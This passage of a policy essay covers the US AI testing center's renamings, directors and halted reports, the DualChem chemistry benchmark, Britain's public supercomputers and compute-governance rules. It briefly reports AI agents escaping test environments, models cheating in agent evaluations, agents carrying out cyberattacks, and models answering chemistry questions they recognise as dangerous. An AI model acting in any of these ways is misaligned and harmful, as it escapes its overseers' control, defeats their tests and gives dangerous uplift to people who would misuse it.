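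| Risks to study | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign systems | — | Assess adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Role abroad | Help accelerate safe AI innovation around the world; work with the UK institute | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of standards |

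The 2024 description is only a few sentences long and the 2026 mission is a full list, so a blank in the middle column does not prove that the institute ignored a subject. The other differences are harder to explain by length. The word "safety" does not appear in the mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is also supposed to both test American companies' products and defend those companies against foreign rules. The second duty gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes, since a foreign regulator could cite a damning report on an American model.

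The word "demonstrable" could be an important restriction. Read strictly, it excludes dangers that nobody has yet shown in a working system, and in 2025 many officials would have put loss of control over AI in that category. That risk became easier to demonstrate in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from several test environments, including one at the UK institute. The center has since worked on this risk, publishing a blog article on how models cheat in agent evaluations and, in the fall, practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

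Cooperation with Britain also continued after the mission changed. The same list includes a joint test that the center and the UK institute ran during the CAISI period. The international network of safety institutes that the Biden administration helped to start continues too, but it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now a network for advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science.

### What the center publishes

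The center has not published most of its evaluations of American models. The CAISI evaluations in NIST's news that name a developer are of Chinese models: several from DeepSeek, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so the center could test them without an agreement and publish the results without having to protect a partner's confidential information. As a result, Americans can read their government's assessment of a Chinese model more easily than its assessment of the models most of them use.

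One test developed with the center did cover frontier models broadly. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it built under a research agreement with the center that dates from February 2025, before the first renaming. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, chosen by experts and checked by reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model refuses. DualChem instead asks realistic questions whose answers could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of synthesizing a protein, where the same process can lead to a good material or a bad one.

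Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67%, or some 400 of the 600. The models also often differed from the experts on how dangerous a question was. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Sehwag had expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions and answer low-risk, high-benefit ones, but Scale found no such pattern.

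The finding about refusals is more useful to a government than the accuracy scores. Officials care about uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, which a question-and-answer test can only approximate. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly may still be of little use to a novice who cannot tell which third is wrong, and a novice in a laboratory faces practical problems that no written answer solves. But if models regularly recognize a risky question and answer it anyway, their safeguards are not working as developers intended, and DualChem can show that directly. The figures come from Scale, and the averages do not show officials which models to worry about.

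DualChem also shows how a small center can get tests it lacks the staff to build. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale supplied the capacity. Whittlestone and Clark would have accepted that division of labor in 2021, provided the government kept the core infrastructure. The core of a benchmark is its questions, which must stay secret because models learn widely distributed tests. Fenkell said Scale had kept the questions from models for that reason. If Scale has the only copy, the government would have to go back to a contractor to retest a model. Fenkell, whose company would benefit from more such work, added that Scale could "go build this over and over again" for other subjects.

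### Two directors in four months

The center went through two directors between April and July 2026. The administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic.

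Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, replaced him the same month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the center's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and has run it since. In November the center still had no permanent director.

Burns's dismissal narrows the field from which the center can hire. Most people who have trained or tested frontier models did so at a handful of companies. The UK institute drew its technical leaders from that group, and its chair sold his stake in Anthropic. If the White House treats past employment at one of those companies as disqualifying, it will have to pick directors from other fields or from companies it is on good terms with. A former employee may favor an old employer or hold a grudge against it, but rules on shareholdings and on which models a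 director may judge would address that without excluding as many qualified candidates.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model evaluations to give more weight to security. White House officials had already made the center take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order.

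Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI and other companies told officials that the center was important and should keep its power. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any office could slow the release of new models.

The documents from that month support the officials who felt the center was losing ground. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order assigned classified benchmarking of models to the National Security Agency and other security and White House offices. It named NIST as a participant only in a separate framework for companies to disclose their models. A national-security memorandum that Trump signed three days later mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center.

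The halt was only partial. The center published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released on June 16, after the Journal's story, and later issued guidance on incidents. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But reports on certain systems had stopped, and Congress began asking why in August. The center also kept a low profile on American models through a summer in which companies disclosed a series of cyberattacks by their own agents.

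It is reasonable to keep some results secret, because an evaluation that describes how a model can break into hospital networks would help anyone who wants to try. But the UK institute's post on Mythos Preview gave officials and businesses information they could act on without explaining how to repeat an attack. US officials could have published in that form.

### Ten million dollars and a new boss

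The center's third name reflects the president's vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and uses the term for AI in general, though in most other writing it means a system far more capable than any human. NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The agency last changed the page on September 30, 2026, the day after Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies at the White House. By October 12 the testing center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

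The center got no new money when it was renamed. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget according to the Associated Press. At the top salary in the British job adverts, that would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. The center makes up some of the difference by drawing on staff from other organizations. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to come as guest researchers or through nonprofit partnerships, as well as through ordinary federal hiring. The center also has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government is considering buying. These arrangements help the center do more with a small budget, but it has to negotiate each one separately, and a guest researcher's first loyalty may be to another organization.

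Testing methods need improvement, as does funding. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An older test of a flight-booking agent would check only whether it had booked the right flight. The agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by reading every step it took.

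In October the administration began moving the center's leadership closer to the president. Three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a story in The Information relayed by Reuters and carried by CNA. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been April, the month of Burns's dismissal. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so the exact arrangement is still unclear.

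Critics see a loss of independence and worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, or politicize decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, because he thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He points to the Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

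Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to White House decision-making on AI. This view has some merit, since the June memorandum left the center out and its budget stayed tiny while it sat wholly within Commerce. An evaluation that reaches the president's advisers before a model's release may also do more good than a public report published afterward.

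The critics have a stronger case about publication than about independence in general. The center never had much independence to lose, since it belonged to a department run by a political appointee and the White House removed its director in April without needing to move any staff. But its senior staff will now report to a group of officials that includes Cairncross, who told the center to stop publishing. He halted its public reports from outside the chain of command, so there is little reason to expect more of them now that he is in it. The promised influence and money would be easy to see in a formal role in approving releases or a budget request, but the center's $10 million allocation had not changed by November.

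The center also has competition. Under the September accord the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing". Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are to set up or hire their own evaluators. By early December the companies had given the White House a timetable, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz. They would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they wanted an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, to review whether they were keeping to the accord. A company can drop an auditor it hires and decides how much access to grant, while the center at least does not depend on the companies for its pay.

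### Bills to put the center into law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has the most advanced proposal for establishing the center in law. The House science committee approved his bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, weeks after the halt to public reports. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would have been its third name but would now be its fourth. The bill would also authorize up to $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and for fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million.

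Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, slightly more than the UK institute receives. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed to do its job. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire, and withdrew that too. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported more money but did not want the center's terms to endanger the bill's progress. The vote was unanimous partly because the committee put off the question of how large the center should be.

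Since 2023, a commerce secretary has been able to close the center on his own authority. A statute would prevent that, but it would do less about the events of 2026, which concerned who runs the center and what it may publish. Presidents keep much control over both unless Congress limits it, for example by giving the director a fixed term or requiring the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time. The publication requirement could still let officials withhold details that would help an attacker.

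Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the center a basis in statute, add safety provisions for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. Combining these measures may help the center by giving supporters of a single national rule a reason to vote for it. It could also make the center, a small testing office with unanimous committee support, part of a much harder fight over whether states may regulate AI at all.

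## Government-owned and government-directed computing power

A testing office with $10 million a year cannot buy much hardware, and neither can most university laboratories. The state can buy computing power for them, or it can leave the chips in private hands and use legal power over the few firms that make chips or rent them out to decide who may buy or rent them. Britain and the EU have concentrated on public ownership, while the United States has made the most ambitious attempts to direct private computing power.

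### Britain's public supercomputers

In spring 2023 the report *The Future of Compute* recommended that Britain set up an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a pool of AI computers for open research. That July the University of Bristol offered to host 3,000 chips. The government asked for as many as the site's five-megawatt power supply could support, and the manufacturers fitted in 5,448 (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). Each chip combines an ordinary processor with an Nvidia H100. The team put the machine in a prefabricated building in a car park and planned to have all of it in service by the end of 2024. It opened in July 2025, later than planned but only 21 months after the contract. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that consultants hired by the government to evaluate AIRR called this speed "remarkable" for public infrastructure.

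Isambard-AI cost the government £225 million. Electricity and staff bring the total above £300 million over an expected life of five to six years. The other early machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring with AMD chips (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). At the end of April a minister still gave Parliament the old chip count, according to Parallel Parliament. By November the government's *AI Research Resource* web page listed a newer system, Zenith, as the Cambridge machine.

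Time on the machines is free. A committee of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, ranks applications by quality and checks them against government priorities. Academics get about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time and companies, mostly small ones, get the rest, according to Olson (2026), *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*. Under the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, first-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and small companies up to 20,000, while a larger scheme that closed in January 2026 gave 50,000 to 150,000. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. About 1,000 projects used Isambard-AI in its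 first year.

The Conservative government announced a supercomputer for Edinburgh in 2023. Labour cancelled the £800 million project in August 2024, saying that its predecessors had never set the money aside, and revived it in June 2025 with £750 million. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, launched the purchase at the end of July 2026 and expects to name a supplier in early 2027 and open the service in early 2028 (EPCC, 2026). The choice of chips is not yet known, but the machine will be able to draw 24 megawatts, about five times Isambard-AI's limit. UKRI chose to close the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than a year before its replacement arrives, a decision EPCC's director called inexplicable.

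### How long Isambard-AI would need for a frontier model

Several American rules have used 10^26 operations of training compute as a threshold. Isambard-AI's designers rate it at 21 exaFLOP/s, which is 2.1 × 10^19 operations a second. Running alone at that rate, it would need:

10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^19 per second) ≈ 4.8 million seconds ≈ 55 days

Training a model on Isambard-AI would take much longer than the computer's rating implies. The rating assumes very low-precision, 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's chips reach it only when they can skip many multiplications by zero. Chips also lose time during training while they wait for data from one another. Meta reported that the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which gives a more realistic rate. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million GPU-hours, or roughly 20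 months on Isambard-AI with no other users.

Private companies run much larger systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. In early November 2026 it put Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 1.11 million, according to a Russian report, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). That is about 200 times Isambard-AI. If Colossus 2 could keep all its chips as busy as Meta kept its 2024 cluster, which is doubtful at that size, it would reach 10^26 operations in three days. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a different site first, one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is just under 5 megawatts,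 so the ratio is nearly the same.

Britain therefore cannot train a frontier model on its public machines. The largest allocation, a million GPU-hours, is about one-eightieth of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. It is enough to train smaller models for particular purposes. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol center, accepts the gap but says, "You can still build something that's good enough." Cosine, a start-up with time on Isambard-AI, is training a model that a British bank could run on its own servers if an American company withdrew its product.

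Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. Isambard-AI's chips sit in groups of four that share 384 gigabytes of fast memory, so three or four groups can hold the model, and the whole machine could run more than 300 copies at once. That is plenty for a team to attack a model's safeguards thousands of times, or to train it a little further and see what it learns to do.

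Adequate testing is becoming more expensive, though, as models take on longer tasks. The UK institute ran models on seven benchmarks with different token budgets and found that small budgets understate what agents can do, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A tester that can't afford enough tokens will report that a model is safer than it is.

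Owning chips does not give a government access to closed models. It could run one on its own computers only if the company handed over the weights, and the British institute's agreements are not known to provide for that.

### American, European and Californian programs

Other governments have chosen different mixes of owning, renting and borrowing.

| Program | Money | Chips | Status | Who gets time |
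| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years | No machine of its own; agencies and companies lend theirs | Pilot since January 2024; search for a permanent operator began in 2025 | US researchers and teachers who apply |
| US Genesis Mission | Shared between the Energy Department and companies | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells planned for one machine, Solstice | First demonstration due by August 2026 | National laboratories and partner companies |
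| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027 | Varies by site | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Start-ups, small firms and researchers |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund for up to five | About 100,000 each | EU changed its rules in January 2026 to permit them | Mostly companies, with a public share |
| California's CalCompute | None in the law that created it | None | Design report due by January 1, 2027 | Undecided; meant for researchers and the public |

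The National Science Foundation launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Relying on donations let the pilot start quickly and left the government with no aging hardware, but donors can stop contributing. Bills to establish the resource in law, introduced in 2023 and 2025, had not passed by the end of 2025.

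President Trump's Genesis Mission, ordered in November 2025, is more centralized. The order directs the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI models for science. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the department would host two machines using AMD chips, the companies would supply equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing time. Solstice, planned with Nvidia and Oracle, would have 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, and newer ones. It comes closest to the scale of private systems because private money helps pay for it.

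The EU's AI factories combine publicly funded supercomputers with advice and training for smaller companies. The largest recent contract went to Bull for LUMI-AI, which will succeed the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. It was Bull's first major deal since the French state took the company back into public ownership (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Britain is outside the EU but takes part through a small partner office at EPCC, which works with a German AI factory for manufacturing and engineering. Gigafactories would be much larger, and the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in them by June 2025.

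California's public cloud, CalCompute, exists only as a plan. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill containing it in 2024, then signed a second, SB 53, in September 2025. The law sets up a group to design the cloud, preferably housed at the University of California, but the work can begin only once the legislature funds it.

### Is a public machine worth buying?

The most obvious objection is cost. Britain plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the British program amounts to about one day of that spending. The money is wasted if the aim is to compete with those companies, but the evidence is better if the aim is to let people do work the companies would not do. In a May 2026 survey,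 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without free access. Users have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a university group studying blood tests for Alzheimer's. A second government-commissioned study estimated a return of £6 for every public pound spent on AI compute, a figure that deserves more caution.

The official estimates of demand call for the most caution. Salmon cites a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimated current British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and said that national facilities meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year, about a thousandth of the estimated total, so the total and the 15% share cannot describe the same demand. Technopolis also warned that its survey probably drew too many existing users of national facilities. Stronger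 evidence of demand is that Isambard-AI runs at over 90% of capacity and that some applicants have asked for ten times more time than was available.

Public machines also age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in the world rankings in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The British plan to expand AIRR twentyfold in five years implies a doubling about every fourteen months. If it succeeds, it would give the country roughly a tenth of the computing power Colossus 2 has now. Older chips can still run experiments, however, and researchers studying how modest-sized models behave lose little when someone else builds a bigger cluster.

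Vendor influence is harder to dismiss. The government's page lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners in AIRR. IT Pro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition* reports that in June 2026 AMD announced a £2 billion British investment plan that includes support for Zenith. A government that has built its research program on a company's chips, and is celebrating that company's investment, may hesitate to regulate it. Ministers answer that they buy from several makers. Doing so protects against a single supplier's prices and shortages, although researchers then have to adapt their software to different chips. It does less to limit the industry's collective influence, since all the makers would prefer governments to buy more. Publishing the terms of these deals, including how much computing time each partner keeps, would let outsiders judge how much influence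 vendors have.

### Why chips give governments leverage

The other proposal starts from the fact that a chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, often without being noticed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four properties that make computing power a good place for governments to intervene.

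- Large-scale computing is detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips together, with the power and cooling to match.
- It is excludable. A seller or a government can deny someone chips, which is not possible with a published research paper.
- It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and record how long they ran.
- Few firms make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

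The properties of computing power let a government see who can build powerful systems, steer resources toward some uses, and enforce rules by cutting off supply. But it can learn from them only how much computing someone does, not its purpose.

Events since 2024 support parts of the argument. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* maps the largest sites from satellite images and building permits, so even a research group without legal powers can already find them. There is also some evidence from China that computing power is excludable. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He depends on Huawei in large part because American export controls stop companies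 from selling advanced chips to China.

Evidence to the contrary also emerged that month. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. He has offered no public proof, and he had reason to blame evasion for an embarrassing result. But remote use is an obvious gap, because a control on shipping chips doesn't stop a customer from renting the same chips over the internet.

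Another limit, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a given level of capability eventually becomes affordable to people whom nobody monitors. The British institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, which suggests how long control of large clusters can delay the spread of a capability. That may be enough time to patch software, but such a short delay is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

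### Knowing who rents the chips

A know-your-customer rule for computing would require cloud providers, the companies that rent out chips by the hour, to establish who their customers are, much as banks must before moving their customers' money. Egan and Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that this allows finer control than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend the service at any time. Recovering a chip after it has left the country is much harder.

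In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to identify the foreign customers of American cloud providers. The providers, and foreign firms that resell their services, would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could restrict accounts linked to attacks. The identity checks rested on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. By the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule.

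The proposal covered only foreigners, so a foreign developer could have hidden behind an American shell company unless the provider checked who owned the company. A customer could also split its work among several providers. Each would see an ordinary order, and only an agency that received reports from all of them could calculate the total.

Cloud customers, who include hospitals, newspapers and political groups, have good reason to object to surveillance, because a government list of who rents computers could be misused. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this danger and would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from monitoring rules. Providers already track how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. A rule that applied only to orders of thousands of chips would affect few customers and would not require access to their data.

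This answer works for identity checks but less well for more ambitious schemes. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every job they run, with its GPU-hours, user, model and data, and publish how their computing divides between improving models and other uses such as serving customers. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of its computing used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, and estimate that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. Those checks require auditors to see more of what companies do. Governments will have to choose how much company secrecy to give up for a reliable count, and the bill-based rule gives up relatively little.

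### The chip-diffusion rule

Most governments could not make much use of these powers alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A British rule on cloud providers would miss nearly all frontier training. The United States can reach further because it also controls exports of chips that use American technology, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend that control to almost the whole world.

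The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Every other country had a default limit of roughly 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027, though purchases of up to about 1,700 a year per company did not count toward it. The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

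Large buyers could avoid the national allowance by obtaining an authorization for their data centers, similar to the data center licenses Microsoft had proposed in 2023. The government would vet each applicant's security and ownership and impose conditions on physical protection, cyber defenses, staff and reporting. A company based in the United States or an allied country could seek a universal authorization, which let it build around the world without a license for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the United States and allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing in the United States. A company based in a middle-group country could seek a national authorization, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents per country by the end of 2027. The government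 could withdraw either kind of authorization, so both fit the definition of a license, though they cover data centers rather than models.

Supporters expected the rule to keep most frontier training in countries that the US government trusted and to make smuggling through third countries harder. Nvidia and Oracle objected that it would help Chinese chipmakers, who would sell to the countries it restricted. The EU also objected because the rule put 17 of its 27 members in the middle group, so Poland would have faced limits that Germany would not.

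The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It is therefore unknown whether the authorizations would have worked, or whether the Commerce Department had enough staff to inspect data centers on several continents. The administration negotiated with individual buyers instead. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips to each of two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, and set security and reporting conditions specific to them.

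## Deciding which models a rule covers

Any license or reporting duty for AI has to define which models it covers. The diffusion rule, for example, required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The term "frontier model" is too vague for a statute by itself. Developers need to know whether the rule applies, preferably before they pay for training, and officials need to be able to check. If the test is too broad, universities and small firms have to file reports about harmless models, and the regulator has to read them, while a test that is too narrow can miss the model that lawmakers were worried about.

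Lawmakers have tried four kinds of criteria: the amount of computation used in training, the cost of that computation, the developer's revenue, and what the model can do when tested.

### Counting operations

A model's training compute depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run. A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress defined a "covered data center" by a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 line in:

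10^26 ÷ (10^20 per second) = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, about a third of its chips' rated speed, the run would last about a month.

A developer can also estimate the total before it starts. The usual approximation is six operations for every weight and every token of training data. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computing again. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

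6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the total that Meta reported.

The table compares some models with three compute thresholds that lawmakers have used. The lowest, 10^23, comes from President Biden's 2023 order and applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins. The costs follow *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which assumes a rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip. The paper calls that price optimistic, and its estimate leaves out staff and earlier experiments.

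| Line | Time at 10^20 operations a second | Cost of computing in 2024 | Published estimates above the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | 17 minutes | $70,000 | GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23; the protein model xTrimoPGLM, about 6 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 28 hours | $7 million | Llama 3.1, 3.8 × 10^25; Gemini Ultra, about 5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 11.6 days | $70 million | Two public models by April 2025 |

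Outside estimates also put GPT-4's training compute between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Inflection-2 falls in the same range. In July 2024, it was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding 10^25, and no developer had reported a model above 10^26.

### How a fixed line ages

The gains in efficiency that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge also undermine a fixed line. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 operations needs only this much three years later:

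10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

The new model would have the same abilities as the old one but fall below both the American threshold of 10^26 and the European threshold of 10^25.

The figure of three times a year is rounded, and the measurement behind it is uncertain. A standard source is a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. With a halving every 14 months, it would take 1.7 × 10^25, still above the European line, and with a halving every 5 months, about 7 × 10^23, far below that line. So a legislator who sets a line today can't know whether it will hold for one year or four. The study's data also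 end before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning after the main training run.

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys also grows, doubling every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning, or increasing about 2.7-fold in three years. Combined with the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to about $1 million after three years.

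Meanwhile the biggest developers use the savings to train larger models, so more and more models cross the line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025. They forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26, with an interval of 45 to 148. They projected that the computing used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models that developers release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only notable models, so the forecasts may be too low. But some of the models will be available only in China or will generate only images, and may fall outside American or European rules.

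A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. By 2028, most models trained with more than 10^26 operations will probably be ordinary, and some trained with less will have the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this gives regulators conflicting reasons to change the threshold. They could lower it to keep up with better algorithms, or raise it to spare smaller firms that can now afford large training runs. They might also raise it if models of that size prove harmless or society learns to cope with them.

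One alternative is a threshold that moves with the size of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would take in a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A testing office could plan its staffing around that estimate. But applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. A company's model could also drop out of the rule because a rival trained a larger one, even though the company's model was as dangerous as before.

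### What the dispute is about

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a "very crude proxy" for the harm a model could cause. Compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, the fit predicts roughly what the model can do, and those capabilities affect how much harm it could cause. They argue that a regulator needs a first filter that is easy to apply, and that every better measure of risk fails as one. A developer knows its training compute before it has a model to test, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the code or the data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold, using the same methods, gets a weaker model.

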